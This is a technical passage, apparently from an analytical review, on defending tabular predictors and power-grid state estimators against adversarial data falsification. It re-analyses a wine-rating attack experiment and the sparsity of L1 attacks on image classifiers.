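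Arce and colleagues proposed protecting the covariates that their sparse attack changed. For a linear predictor with a clear largest weight, a full-budget L1 attack identifies the best single covariate to protect, but not how much protecting it would help. The attack (1, 0, 0, 0) is optimal for the weights (3, 2, 1, 0.5), (3, 2.99, 1, 0.5) and (3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Freezing sugar, the first covariate, leaves the attacker 67 percent of the original shift with the first set of weights, almost 100 percent with the second and 3 percent with the third.

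An optimal L2 attack is more informative, because it changes each covariate in proportion to its weight. If the protected covariates account for a share $s$ of the perturbation's squared length, the residual shift is $\sqrt{1-s}$ of the original. On the juice sheet, sugar accounts for 63 percent of the squared length, so freezing it leaves $\sqrt{0.37}$, or 61 percent, of the original shift. Someone who sees only the L2 attack can therefore calculate how much protecting any set of covariates would reduce the shift. An L∞ attack reveals only the signs of the weights, since it moves every covariate by the full $\varepsilon$.

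To find out which covariate a sparse attack will change next, the defender has to freeze the one it changed and run the attack again. On the juice sheet, the L1 attack moves from sugar to acidity, then to clarity and then to colour, and the shift falls to 67, 33 and 17 percent of its original size after each protection. An agency that knows its own linear weights can calculate these numbers from them without running the attack. It can't do this for a neural network or for attackers it only observes, and a record of past attacks shows only what attackers change while their preferred covariate is unprotected.

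Attackers can do the same search without seeing the model's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies an attacker who can submit examples to a linear classifier and sees only whether each one passes. The attacker starts with one flagged example and one passing example, and changes the flagged example's covariates one at a time to match the passing example's until the classification changes. This takes at most as many queries as there are covariates, and the last covariate changed must have a non-zero weight. The attacker then takes an example near the decision boundary and finds how far each other covariate has to move to change the classification, which gives that covariate's relative weight.

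If the agency secretly replaces declared sugar with a laboratory value, the same procedure assigns declared sugar a weight of zero, and the producer targets acidity instead. Keeping the protection secret therefore delays the producer at best.

### Making changes costlier

Most protection, including audits and fines, makes lying more expensive but not impossible. In *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) consider it too strong to assume that a defender can fully protect an electricity meter. They instead assume that the cost of compromising each meter rises with the amount the defender spends on it.

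The same idea works for a predictor. The factors $a_i$ from the previous section measure how hard it is to change each covariate. Suppose the agency can choose them freely, as long as they add up to a fixed total $A$. Freezing covariate $i$ corresponds to an infinite $a_i$.

Under L1, the largest shift is $\varepsilon$ times the highest ratio $|w_i|/a_i$. Lowd and Meek prove the matching result for a classifier: the cheapest way past it changes only the covariate with the highest ratio. Call the highest ratio $t$. Every price must then be at least $|w_i|/t$, and adding these up gives $A \ge \|w\|_1/t$, so $t$ cannot be lower than $\|w\|_1/A$. Prices proportional to the absolute weights,

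$$a_i = A\,\frac{|w_i|}{\|w\|_1},$$

reach this minimum. The attacker then gets the same return from every covariate.

Under L2, the largest shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/a_i^2}$. Raising $a_i$ slightly lowers the sum under the root at the rate $2w_i^2/a_i^3$. At the best allocation this rate has to be the same for every covariate, since otherwise the agency could gain by moving some of the total from one to another. So $a_i^3$ is proportional to $w_i^2$, and

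$$a_i = A\,\frac{|w_i|^{2/3}}{\sum_j |w_j|^{2/3}}.$$

The sum is convex in the prices, so this is the minimum. The table shows both allocations for the juice sheet when the prices total 4, as they do when all four equal 1.

| Attacker | Sugar | Acidity | Clarity | Colour | Shift | Shift with equal prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.85 | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 1.63 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.57 | 1.20 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 3.05 | 3.77 |

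The best protection is spread more evenly across covariates against an L2 attacker than against an L1 attacker, because the L2 attacker also uses the less influential covariates. The best protection reduces the shift by a fifth against L2 and by almost half against L1.

Both allocations make clarity and colour easier to falsify than before, which is reasonable only if the agency is setting up its checks from scratch. If the prices are already 1 and the agency can add one unit in total, its best defence against L1 is to raise sugar to 1.8 and acidity to 1.2, which cuts the shift from 3 to 1.67. If it put the whole unit on sugar, the producer would switch to acidity and get a shift of 2. Against L2, the best prices are 1.70 for sugar and 1.30 for acidity. So part of the added unit should go to acidity, even though the original L1 attack never touched it.

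In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) assume that an expert reviewing loan applications looks hardest at the features that matter most, such as income. Their attack therefore penalizes each change in proportion to the feature's importance, measured by its correlation with the outcome. On four credit datasets, the attack flipped the decisions of neural networks almost 95 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time on the dataset where it did worst. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as long as those of DeepFool, which looks for a short perturbation without regard to importance.

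This shows that the attacker could still succeed by changing less important features, but had to make larger changes. It does not show how well penalizing changes to important features works against an attacker with a fixed perturbation budget, because an attack could count as successful at any perturbation size, as long as each feature stayed within its range in the data. On the Australian Credit dataset, the perturbations, weighted by importance, were four times as large as the distance between an applicant and their nearest neighbour. The attack also treated discrete features as continuous, so some of the altered applications may be impossible to submit.

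### When the largest weight is the wrong one to protect

Range limits alone can change which covariate is best to protect. Take a juice with sugar at 0.9, acidity at 0.3, clarity at 0.5 and colour at 0.2, on scales that end at 1. With an L1 budget of 1, the producer can shift the estimate by 1.9, and 1.4 of that comes from acidity because sugar has almost no room left. Freezing sugar still leaves a shift of 1.7, while freezing acidity leaves 1.0, even though acidity has the smaller weight. For a juice with little sugar, freezing sugar protects more. An agency that has to choose one laboratory test for all products should therefore look at the sheets it receives as well as the weights.

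Non-linear predictors cause more trouble. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5)$$

at the point (0, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), so a defender who ranks by gradient protects $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. An attacker with an L1 budget of 1 gets a shift of 1 from $x_1$ and of 2.5 from $x_2$. They would have used $x_2$ anyway, so protecting $x_1$ achieves nothing. For budgets below 0.625 the gradient gives the right answer, which means that the order of protection depends on how much the attacker can spend.

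The same problem arises in explaining neural networks. *Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* (2023) criticizes gradients as a measure of importance because they jump at thresholds and vanish when an output has saturated, that is, stopped responding to further increases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) instead compares the output with its value at a reference input, which can reveal an effect where the gradient is zero. A defender can likewise compare the prediction at the honest values with the prediction after one covariate has moved as far as the budget allows. In the example, the difference is 1 for $x_1$ and 2.5 for $x_2$.

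In the extreme case of predictors built from decision trees, the output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero at almost every input and a gradient ranking would identify no covariates to protect. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, searched without gradients for the nearest input that changes the prediction, and found boosted trees and random forests extremely susceptible on a digit-recognition task.

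Measuring larger changes one covariate at a time still misses interactions. Suppose two covariates start at 0 and the attacker can raise each by up to 1. If the prediction is the larger of the two, raising either one shifts it by 1, so the attacker can still achieve the full shift when one is frozen. If the prediction is the smaller of the two, the attacker must raise both to shift it, so freezing one prevents any shift.

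The Shapley value, a popular measure of importance, averages what a covariate adds to the prediction over all the orders in which the covariates could change. It is 0.5 for each covariate in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Yet *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the literature, describes a defence that uses approximate Shapley values to select the most important features an attacker can alter, and adds constraints on those. It is the only defence in the review designed specifically for tabular data, and the review finds that researchers have done little to test such defences against attacks. Shapley values may be a reasonable way to shortlist covariates for protection, but the defender still has to attack the protected predictor to measure how much the protection helps.

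### Correlated covariates and plausible lies

The budgets so far ignore whether the altered values make sense together. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, give the example of a credit card application, where the number of dependents tends to go with the applicant's age. To account for such patterns they limit the Mahalanobis distance,

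$$\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta} \;\le\; \varepsilon,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. For uncorrelated covariates with unit variance this is the ordinary L2 norm. Otherwise, changes that follow the usual pattern use little of the budget and changes that break it use a lot.

If two covariates have unit variance, a correlation of 0.98 and equal weights of 1, raising both by one standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0. Raising only one gives a distance of about 5.0, because covariates this highly correlated rarely differ by a full standard deviation.

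Under a plain L2 budget, the largest shift is $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, and freezing one covariate leaves $\varepsilon$, or 71 percent. Under the Mahalanobis budget, the largest shift is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2 + 2(0.98)} \approx 1.99\,\varepsilon .$$

If the agency freezes the second covariate, a change of $\delta_1$ in the first has a squared distance of $\delta_1^2/(1 - 0.98^2)$, so the attacker can change it by at most $0.199\,\varepsilon$. This leaves the attacker 10 percent of the effect possible with neither covariate frozen. For a general correlation $\rho$, the share is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which goes to zero as the correlation approaches 1. The laboratory test constrains both covariates, because a false value for one would not fit the true value of the other.

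With more covariates, the residual shift is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{w_U^\top\,\Sigma_{U|P}\,w_U},$$

where $\Sigma_{U|P}$ is the covariance that remains among the unprotected covariates once the protected ones are known (for normally distributed data, their conditional covariance). A covariate is therefore worth protecting if it has a large weight or if it helps to predict the others.

Suppose a third covariate, uncorrelated with the other two, has a weight of 1.1. Under a plain L2 budget, freezing it protects the predictor best, leaving the attacker 79 percent of the shift, compared with 83 percent if either of the others is frozen. Under the Mahalanobis budget, freezing the third covariate leaves 88 percent, while freezing one of the correlated pair leaves 49 percent.

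Even a covariate with no weight can be worth protecting. If a lender's predictor uses declared income and ignores tax paid, and the two have a correlation of 0.98, verifying tax paid reduces the shift an attacker can cause through income by 80 percent, provided the lender checks that the two figures agree. This could be useful when nobody can measure the influential covariate.

Correlation does not always help the defender, though. With weights of 1 and −1 on the same pair, an attacker wants to move the two covariates in opposite directions, which is implausible given their correlation. The largest shift is only $0.2\,\varepsilon$ before either covariate is frozen, and freezing one leaves 99.5 percent of it.

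All of this depends on someone rejecting implausible sheets, or on the attacker believing that someone will. Erdemir and colleagues know the original values when they use the distance to choose perturbations for training a more robust network. An agency sees only the altered sheet, but it can measure how far the submitted values lie from the bulk of the data, as *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes for judging attacks. Under this check, the producer of an average juice has the full $\varepsilon$ in every direction, while one whose juice is already unusual has less room in some directions and more in others.

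A strict check also rejects some honest sheets. If two covariates follow a normal distribution, a cut-off at a distance of 2 rejects 13.5 percent of honest sheets. A cut-off at 3 rejects only 1.1 percent, but it lets the producer of an average juice shift the values on the sheet 50 percent further.

### Protecting meters on a power grid

Electricity grids take this cross-checking to its limit, since exact physical relations connect their readings. A control centre needs to know the voltage phase angle at each bus, or junction, of the network. It estimates $n$ unknown angles $\theta$ from $m$ power readings $z$, where $m$ is larger than $n$. In the usual linear approximation,

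$$z = H\theta + e,$$

where $H$ is a known matrix with one row per meter and $e$ is measurement noise. The centre computes a least-squares estimate $\hat\theta = Mz$, where $M$ is a matrix with $MH = I$. It then checks the residual $z - H\hat\theta$, the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain, and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Liu, Ning and Reiter, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to evade this alarm. An attacker who adds $a = Hc$ to the readings, for some vector $c$, changes the estimate to $\hat\theta + c$. The residual is then $z + Hc - H(\hat\theta + c) = z - H\hat\theta$, the same as before the attack. The false readings describe a state the grid could be in, so the check cannot detect them. Bi and Zhang (2013), in *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks*,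 cite an experiment in which such an attack biased a modern estimator by more than 50 percent of the nominal value without setting off an alarm.

The defender can secure some of the meters, for instance with guards or tamper-proof communications. Let $H_P$ be the rows of $H$ for the protected meters. Bobba and colleagues prove in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that this protection blocks every undetectable attack if and only if $H_P$ has rank $n$, which means that the protected readings alone would determine all the angles.

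An attack $a$ leaves the residual unchanged only if $a = HMa$, which means $a = Hc$ with $c = Ma$. It leaves the protected meters' readings unchanged only if $H_P c = 0$. If $H_P$ has rank $n$, the only solution is $c = 0$, and the attack changes nothing. If the rank is lower, some non-zero $c$ satisfies $H_P c = 0$, and the attacker can shift the angles by any multiple of $c$ without changing a protected meter's reading.

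A set of meters must contain at least $n$ meters to have rank $n$. An attacker who controls $m - n + 1$ meters can always succeed, because there are at most $n - 1$ meters they do not control. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) credits this count to Liu and colleagues.

Ranking the meters by influence can produce a set that fails this test. Suppose a grid has two unknown angles. Meters A and B measure the first directly, and C, D and E measure the second. Each angle's estimate is the average of its readings, so a unit error in A or B moves the first estimate by 1/2, while a unit error in C, D or E moves the second by 1/3. If the defender can protect only two meters and chooses the most influential, they protect A and B. The attacker can then add the same amount to C, D and E and move the second estimate as far as they like. Protecting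 A and C instead would block every undetectable attack.

Bi and Zhang's example has five buses, one of which is the reference, so there are four unknown angles, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. The table gives the noise-free reading of each of the six meters. The coefficients in each reading form one row of $H$.

| Meter | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | $-\theta_1$ |
| 2 | $\theta_1 - \theta_3$ |
| 3 | $\theta_4 - \theta_2$ |
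| 4 | $\theta_3 - \theta_4$ |
| 5 | $2\theta_2 - \theta_1 - \theta_4$ |
| 6 | $2\theta_3 - \theta_1 - \theta_4$ |

Protecting meters 1 to 4 is enough, since their rows have rank 4. If meters 1, 2, 4 and 6 are protected instead, the attacker can still falsify meters 3 and 5 in the right proportion to shift the second angle by any amount, because none of the protected meters' rows involves that angle.

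Deng and colleagues use the same network to show how partial hardening works. To alter the first angle alone, an attacker has to falsify meters 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the attack costs the sum of what those four meters cost to compromise. The defender divides a budget among the meters to make whichever angle costs least to alter as expensive as possible. If all meters start out equally costly to compromise, that is the second angle, which requires falsifying only two meters.

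Their model considers attacks on one angle at a time, but they acknowledge that an attack on several angles could take less effort, as it does in this network. Every row of $H$ except the first adds up to zero, so an attacker who falsifies only meter 1 shifts all four angles by the same amount and goes undetected. A defender guided by the effort each one-angle attack takes would protect meters 3 and 5 first, which would not prevent this attack.

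Large grids have hundreds of unknown angles, and few operators could secure that many meters at once. In *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011), Kim and Poor point out that picking the best subset of meters to protect is a hard combinatorial problem, and propose a fast greedy algorithm for selecting one.

In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg find the attacks that need the fewest meters, protect the meter that appears in most of them, and repeat the search after each protection. They also consider an operator who can secure all the meters at a substation together, in which case the number of sites to protect can be much smaller than $n$.

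Influence still has some use in identifying likely targets on a power grid. In *Sensitivity-Based Vulnerability Assessment of State Estimation*, Constante-Flores, Conejo and Wang (2020) count a measurement among those most likely to attract an attacker only if it strongly affects the estimates and its corruption would probably go undetected.

The theorem covers only attacks that leave the residual unchanged. Real readings are noisy, so the alarm has to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can go undetected by staying within that tolerance. With meters A and C protected and no other noise, raising B by $b$ moves the first angle by $b/2$ and gives the residual a length of $b/\sqrt{2}$. The attacker can therefore shift the angle by up to about $0.7\tau$ without setting off the alarm. Without the protection, they could shift it by any amount.

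## The wine experiment that proposed the defence

Arce and colleagues proposed protecting influential covariates after comparing two attacks on a single wine. They did not then protect any covariates and repeat the attack, so they did not test the defence. But their paper prints both perturbations in full, which is enough to estimate roughly how well the defence would have worked.

### The winery and its target

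In their scenario, a winery measures eleven chemical properties of a wine and may declare slightly different values to a rating agency. The agency predicts the wine's quality with a Bayesian neural network, a network whose weights have a posterior distribution instead of fixed values. It has one hidden layer of three units. The training data are 4,898 Portuguese white wines with quality scores from 3 to 9. The market value of a bottle is

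$$g(x,y) = \exp(y^2/100) - c(x),$$

where $y$ is the quality and $c(x)$ the production cost. An honest declaration gives an expected value of about 1.4, and the winery wants the agency to arrive at 3.

This target is very ambitious. A false declaration does not change what the wine cost to make, so the gain has to come from the exponential term. Arce and colleagues leave the cost out of their later tests. With the cost left out, a value of 1.4 corresponds to a quality of about 5.8, and a value of 3 to about 10.5, which is well above the highest score in the data. An agency that compared its predictions with its own scale would notice a fully successful attack.

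The scenario is also hypothetical. The data come from *Modeling wine preferences by data mining from physicochemical properties* (2009) by Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues, several of whom worked for the region's viticulture commission. According to OpenML's *Data Description*, the commission's computer system managed the testing of each sample, from the producer's request to the laboratory and sensory analysis. The real certifier therefore had measurements of all eleven covariates and did not rely on the winery to report any of them.

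### How the attack searches

The expected value has no exact formula for this network, so the attack estimates it by sampling. It starts from the honest sheet and repeats five steps:

1. Draw network weights from the posterior and a quality score from each resulting prediction. The average of $g$ over these draws estimates the expected value $\mu(x')$ at the current sheet $x'$.
2. Draw a second, independent set of samples and use it to estimate the gradient of $\mu(x')$.
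3. Multiply the gradient by $2(\mu(x') - G^*)$, where $G^*$ is the target. This gives the gradient of the squared distance to the target.
4. Take a small step in the opposite direction.
5. If the sheet is now outside the budget, project it back.

The two sets of samples have to be independent because step 3 multiplies two estimates. If both came from the same draws, their errors would be correlated and the product would be wrong on average.

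In step 2, the attack adds two terms for each sample and averages the sums. One is the direct effect of the sheet on $g$ with the quality score held fixed. The other reflects how a change to the sheet makes the sampled score more or less likely. With normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, this second term is

$$g \cdot \frac{y - m}{\sigma^2}\,\nabla m,$$

where $m$ is the network's output for the sheet. Scores above the network's output therefore push the sheet towards higher predicted quality, scores below it push the other way, and the high scores win because $g$ gives them more weight.

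With an L2 budget of 0.5, this search reaches the target of 3. Arce and colleagues compare it with a one-step attack that estimates the gradient once and moves every covariate by $\varepsilon$. They find that the one-step attack needs a larger $\varepsilon$ and is less stable. The comparison is hard to interpret because, if the one-step attack moves all eleven covariates by $\varepsilon$, its L2 size is $\sqrt{11}\,\varepsilon$, more than three times the nominal budget.

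### The two perturbations

Arce and colleagues compared the norms by running the search with a budget of 0.3 in L1 and again in L2. The table gives their results. They neither number the columns nor name the covariates, so the names here assume that they kept the order of the public dataset. The last column is calculated from the L2 column and is not in their paper.

| Covariate | Honest value | L1 attack | L2 attack | L2 attack projected onto the L1 budget |
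|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Fixed acidity | 0.164 | −0.006 | −0.057 | −0.006 |
| 2 Volatile acidity | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.022 |
| 3 Citric acid | 0.199 | 0 | −0.019 | 0 |
| 4 Residual sugar | 0.006 | −0.081 | −0.133 | −0.082 |
| 5 Chlorides | 0.086 | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| 6 Free sulphur dioxide | 0.073 | 0 | −0.035 | 0 |
| 7 Total sulphur dioxide | 0.283 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 8 Density | 0.087 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.175 |
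| 9 pH | 0.482 | 0 | −0.028 | 0 |
| 10 Sulphates | 0.267 | 0 | −0.034 | 0 |
| 11 Alcohol | 0.290 | −0.012 | −0.061 | −0.010 |

The L1 attack changes six of the eleven covariates, and the L2 attack changes all of them. From this, Arce and colleagues conclude that a defender should identify the most influential covariates, which they equate with "those with non-zero perturbations". They write that "prioritizing protection of these covariates from manipulation could serve as an effective defense".

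Based on the table, density and sugar account for 86 percent of the L1 attack's total change. The effective support is 2.4 for the L1 attack, which changes six covariates, and 6.6 for the L2 attack, which changes eleven. The L1 attack is therefore sparser than the number of changed covariates implies, and the L2 attack is less evenly spread.

The L2 attack is stronger than the L1 attack, even though $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 for both. Its L1 size is 0.77, more than two and a half times the L1 attacker's limit, while the L1 attack has an L2 size of only 0.195. Some of the difference in shape therefore comes from allowing the L2 attacker a much larger perturbation.

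### Where the zeros come from

For a linear predictor, the best full-budget L1 attack changes one covariate, but the printed L1 attack changes six, four of them by less than 0.02. The last column of the table suggests that the printed attack is the L2 attack projected onto an L1 budget of 0.3, which means soft-thresholding it by about 0.051. The projection has zeros in the same five places as the printed attack, and no entry differs by more than 0.005.

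A search would produce this if it followed the gradient for a distance of about 0.3, projected the result and stopped. With more steps, it would normally keep moving the budget towards density, as the producer in the juice example did with sugar. If the L2 attack follows the direction of the gradient, the printed L1 attack shifts the prediction by about a fifth less than changing density alone by 0.3 would.

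The match doesn't prove that the search stopped early. If the network is curved, the best L1 attack may involve several covariates. Noise in the sampled gradients could also keep small entries away from zero. Arce and colleagues leave the number of iterations and the step size to their code repository, so readers can't tell from the paper alone whether the search stopped early.

The zeros in the L1 attack matter to the defence because they determine which covariates the defender leaves unprotected. The L2 attack changes chlorides by 0.054 and total sulphur dioxide by 0.050, so they appear almost equally influential, yet the L1 attack changes only chlorides of the two. Projecting the L2 attack would leave five covariates changed if the attack were 10 percent longer and seven if it were 10 percent shorter. A defender who protects every covariate with a non-zero entry therefore uses a cut-off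 that depends on the budget and possibly on when the search stopped.

### Values that no wine could have

The L1 attack lowers residual sugar by 0.081, from 0.006 to −0.075. Whether this is possible depends on the scale, which the paper does not describe. All eleven honest values lie between 0 and 1, which is consistent with a common rescaling that sets the lowest value in the data to 0 and the highest to 1. Residual sugar in the dataset runs from 0.6 to 65.8 grams per litre. Under that rescaling, the honest wine has about 1 gram per litre, and the L1 attack lowers the declared value to about −4.3.

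The search allows this because its only constraint is the norm. Nothing keeps a covariate within its range.

The printed rows may instead give the honest value minus the declared one, which would reverse every sign. The printed signs look odd because the winery would be raising its declared volatile acidity and lowering its declared sugar to seem better, while in *3.8 Linear regression model*, a worked example with wine data, predicted quality falls with volatile acidity and rises with sugar. With the signs reversed, the declared sugar becomes about 6.3 grams per litre, an ordinary value. But density then falls from 0.087 to −0.089, lower than in any wine in the data if the scale is the one just described, and the L2 attack takes volatile acidity below its lowest recorded value.

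With either reading, at least one declared value is outside the recorded range, although in the scenario the false sheet is supposed to be indistinguishable from the true one in routine checks. The two largest changes are also hard to reconcile, because dissolved sugar makes wine denser but both attacks move sugar and density in opposite directions. An agency might catch the lie by checking whether the two figures fit together, without measuring either.

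### An estimate of what protection would have left

The L2 attack uses its whole budget, so if the search converged, the perturbation has the same direction as the gradient at the altered wine. Treating this gradient as constant makes the network a linear predictor with weights proportional to the L2 column. The residual-shift formula then estimates the effect of freezing some covariates.

Other results in the paper suggest that a linear approximation is reasonable for this task. Arce and colleagues also fitted Bayesian linear regressions to three datasets and used attacks with L2 budgets to push the predicted mean towards twice the average outcome. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared error) remaining between the prediction and the attacker's target.

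| Dataset | No attack | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| California house values | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |

On wine, a budget of 0.2 moved the prediction by 1.87 quality points, or about 9.4 points per unit of budget. At that rate, raising the quality from 5.8 to 10.5 would take a budget of 0.5, the same as the attack on the neural network needed. This match is only weak evidence that the network is close to linear in this region, because it compares one wine with an average over many and assumes that both experiments used the same scale.

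With the L2 column as weights, freezing density leaves 66 percent of the largest L2 shift and 59 percent of the largest L1 shift. Freezing all six covariates that the L1 attack touched leaves 26 and 22 percent. The winery would need an L2 budget of about 0.76 instead of 0.5 to reach the target with density frozen, and about 1.9 with all six frozen, if the network stayed linear that far.

These numbers ignore the ranges of the covariates. Suppose the agency rejects any value below the lowest in its data. The result then depends heavily on whether the printed signs are right:

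| Assumption | L1 shift left, density frozen | L1 shift left, six frozen | L2 shift left, density frozen | L2 shift left, six frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No range limits | 59% | 22% | 66% | 26% |
| Range limits, signs as printed | 33% | 22% | 55% | 28% |
| Range limits, signs reversed | 83% | 31% | 77% | 31% |

With the printed signs, sugar can barely fall any further, so an L1 attacker who loses density has to turn to volatile acidity, which has about a third of density's influence. With the signs reversed, density has little room to move, so the attacker already puts most of the budget on sugar, and protecting density removes only a small part of the attack. Freezing sugar would then work better against L1, leaving 69 percent of the attack instead of 83, even though density has the larger weight.

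Freezing six covariates removes roughly 70 to 80 percent of the shift in every row. But it requires independently measuring more than half of the covariates, and it still leaves the L2 attacker with more than a quarter of the original effect. These figures are all for one wine, and another wine could have a different gradient.

### Attackers who know only some covariates

The paper comes closest to testing protection in a set of experiments on attackers with limited knowledge. These reuse the winery scenario, with four runs per setting from slightly different starting points. In two of the experiments, the attacker knows only seven of the eleven covariates, fits a substitute network to those seven, computes the attack on the substitute and applies it to the agency's full network. The table shows how far the expected value remained from the target of 3 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Without an attack,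 it is about 1.6 away.

| What the attacker knows | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| The seven most predictive covariates | 0.43 |
| All covariates, but a third of the training data | 0.73 |
| The seven least predictive covariates | 1.36 |

At this budget, an attacker with full knowledge reached the target, and one with all the data but the wrong network architecture did about as well.

An attacker who doesn't know about a covariate leaves it unchanged, so the attack in the last row resembles one against a defence that freezes the four most predictive covariates. It closes only 15 percent of the gap in value. Arce and colleagues call it reasonably effective, which seems generous judged by value alone but is more defensible judged by quality. Because value rises ever faster with quality, a distance of 1.36 corresponds to a predicted quality of about 7.0, which means the winery has gained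 more than a point in data where scores run from 3 to 9.

The first row resembles freezing the four least predictive covariates. This barely protects the agency, since the attacker still gets the predicted quality to about 9.7. Together, the two rows suggest that the choice of which covariates to freeze matters a great deal, which supports the idea behind the proposed defence.

They still only approximate a protection test. A substitute network trained on seven covariates gives them different weights from the ones they have in the full network. Without density, for example, it will use sugar and alcohol as proxies for it, so the attack follows the wrong gradient. A winery that knew the full network and could alter the same seven covariates would compute the right gradient, and could do at least as well within the same budget. The distance of 1.36 therefore probably overstates what freezing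 the other four covariates would achieve against an adaptive attacker.

The experiment also ranks covariates by predictive power instead of influence, so the four that stay unchanged may not be the four with the largest weights. There are only eleven covariates, so the two groups of seven have three in common.

Arce and colleagues repeated these tests for an attacker who wants to steer the whole predictive distribution to one with twice the mean and twice the standard deviation. Only the attacker with the seven least predictive covariates did markedly worse. The attacker with the seven most predictive covariates beat the full-knowledge attacker at small budgets. An attacker with more information should never do worse, so this result probably reflects how hard it is to search for the best attack.

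### Attacks on the model's uncertainty

In some of the paper's experiments, attackers try to make the model look more or less certain than it should be. For the winery's wine, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.7 raised the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9 and widened the distribution. Arce and colleagues also attacked a network that classifies images of handwritten digits and uses its own uncertainty to filter out pictures that aren't digits. An L2 budget of 0.5 made the network so uncertain about real digits that the filter became nearly useless. It was harder to make the network falsely confident about pictures of letters.

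Collinearity, a strong correlation between covariates, can affect whether these attacks change the predictive variance. In a linear regression with 1,000 observations and two independent covariates, an attack with an L2 budget of 2 could not change the variance because the data had determined both weights precisely. When the covariates had a correlation of about 0.98, an attack of the same size increased the variance, but it also moved the mean, which the attacker did not want.

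This is because such data contain few examples in which one covariate is high and the other low, so the model is less certain about the difference between the two weights. An attacker can exploit this by moving the covariates apart. But the effect should be modest. If the noise variance is 1, as in the paper's first experiment, the formula for the predictive variance implies an increase of at most about 5 percent at this budget, while the attacker wanted to quadruple it.

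In the earlier example of two covariates with equal weights, correlation helped the defender because the agency checked whether the declared values fitted together. Nobody makes such a check in this experiment, so the attacker can submit combinations that almost never occur. Removing one of two collinear covariates reduces uncertainty about the model's weights, but the defender can then no longer check the remaining value against the other.

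### The authors' verdict and their later work

Arce and colleagues list three possible mitigations: reducing collinearity, protecting key covariates and keeping model details secret. They say these "remain only partial solutions" and call for models designed with security in mind from the start.

Their evidence that secrecy protects a model is mixed. In the two-covariate regression, an attacker who had to use different training data and a different prior did much worse at budgets above 0.3 and never managed to increase the model's uncertainty. But in the wine experiment, hiding the network's architecture made almost no difference.

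The same team used the wine data again in a second paper, *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025; revised June 2026). Its defences change the model or the way it makes predictions, and leave the attacker free to alter every covariate. One group of defences trains the network on sheets that a simulated attacker has altered at random. The other keeps the ordinary network and, when a sheet arrives, infers what the original values probably were.

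They attacked a larger network, with two hidden layers of sixteen units each, using an L2 budget of 2. The table gives the typical error in predicted quality on unaltered sheets and under the attack that did the most damage to the undefended network.

| Defence | Honest sheets | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 |
| Training on a mixture of honest and randomly varied attacked sheets | 0.74 | 1.53 |
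| Training against a second network that learns to attack | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Inferring the honest values | 1.11 | 1.08 |

With the last defence, the attack barely changes the error, but the error on unaltered sheets is about 50% higher than the undefended network's (1.11 instead of 0.75). Training against a learned attacker reduces accuracy much less.

These experiments show that a defender can greatly reduce the damage from dense attacks on this dataset without measuring anything independently. None of them uses an L1 budget. They also don't freeze any covariates, so they don't show whether protecting density or sugar would have reduced the damage further.

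## How sparse attacks are on images and tabular data

Protecting density would stop the winery if its L1 attack could not succeed by changing other covariates. If the attack changed density only because that was easiest, the winery could change other covariates instead. Shirian and colleagues ran an image experiment that helps distinguish these cases. They kept the attacker's L1 budget the same but limited how much any single value in the image could change.

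### Capping each change

A perturbation $\delta$ of an image $x$ had to satisfy three conditions:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 .$$

Here $B$ is the L1 budget and $c$ is the cap on the change to each value. Each pixel has three colour values, usually stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a cap of 32/255 allows a change of up to 32 steps. With $c = 1$ the cap has no effect. An attacker has to change at least $B/c$ values to use the whole budget.

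They tested three L1 attacks: Croce and Hein's APGD, Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE, and FMN, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. They ran each attack on six ordinary networks, two each for CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), for 18 settings in all. The budget was 4 for the small images and 20 for the photographs. They kept each attack's usual search rule, but after each step they projected the perturbation onto all three limits at once, by soft thresholding followed by clipping.

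For each setting, Shirian and colleagues then found the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95 percent of its uncapped success rate. These caps were all between 2/255 and 32/255. With them, the median setting kept 97 percent of its uncapped success rate, the largest change to any value fell by about 80 percent, and the effective support nearly tripled. The table gives five of the 18 settings.

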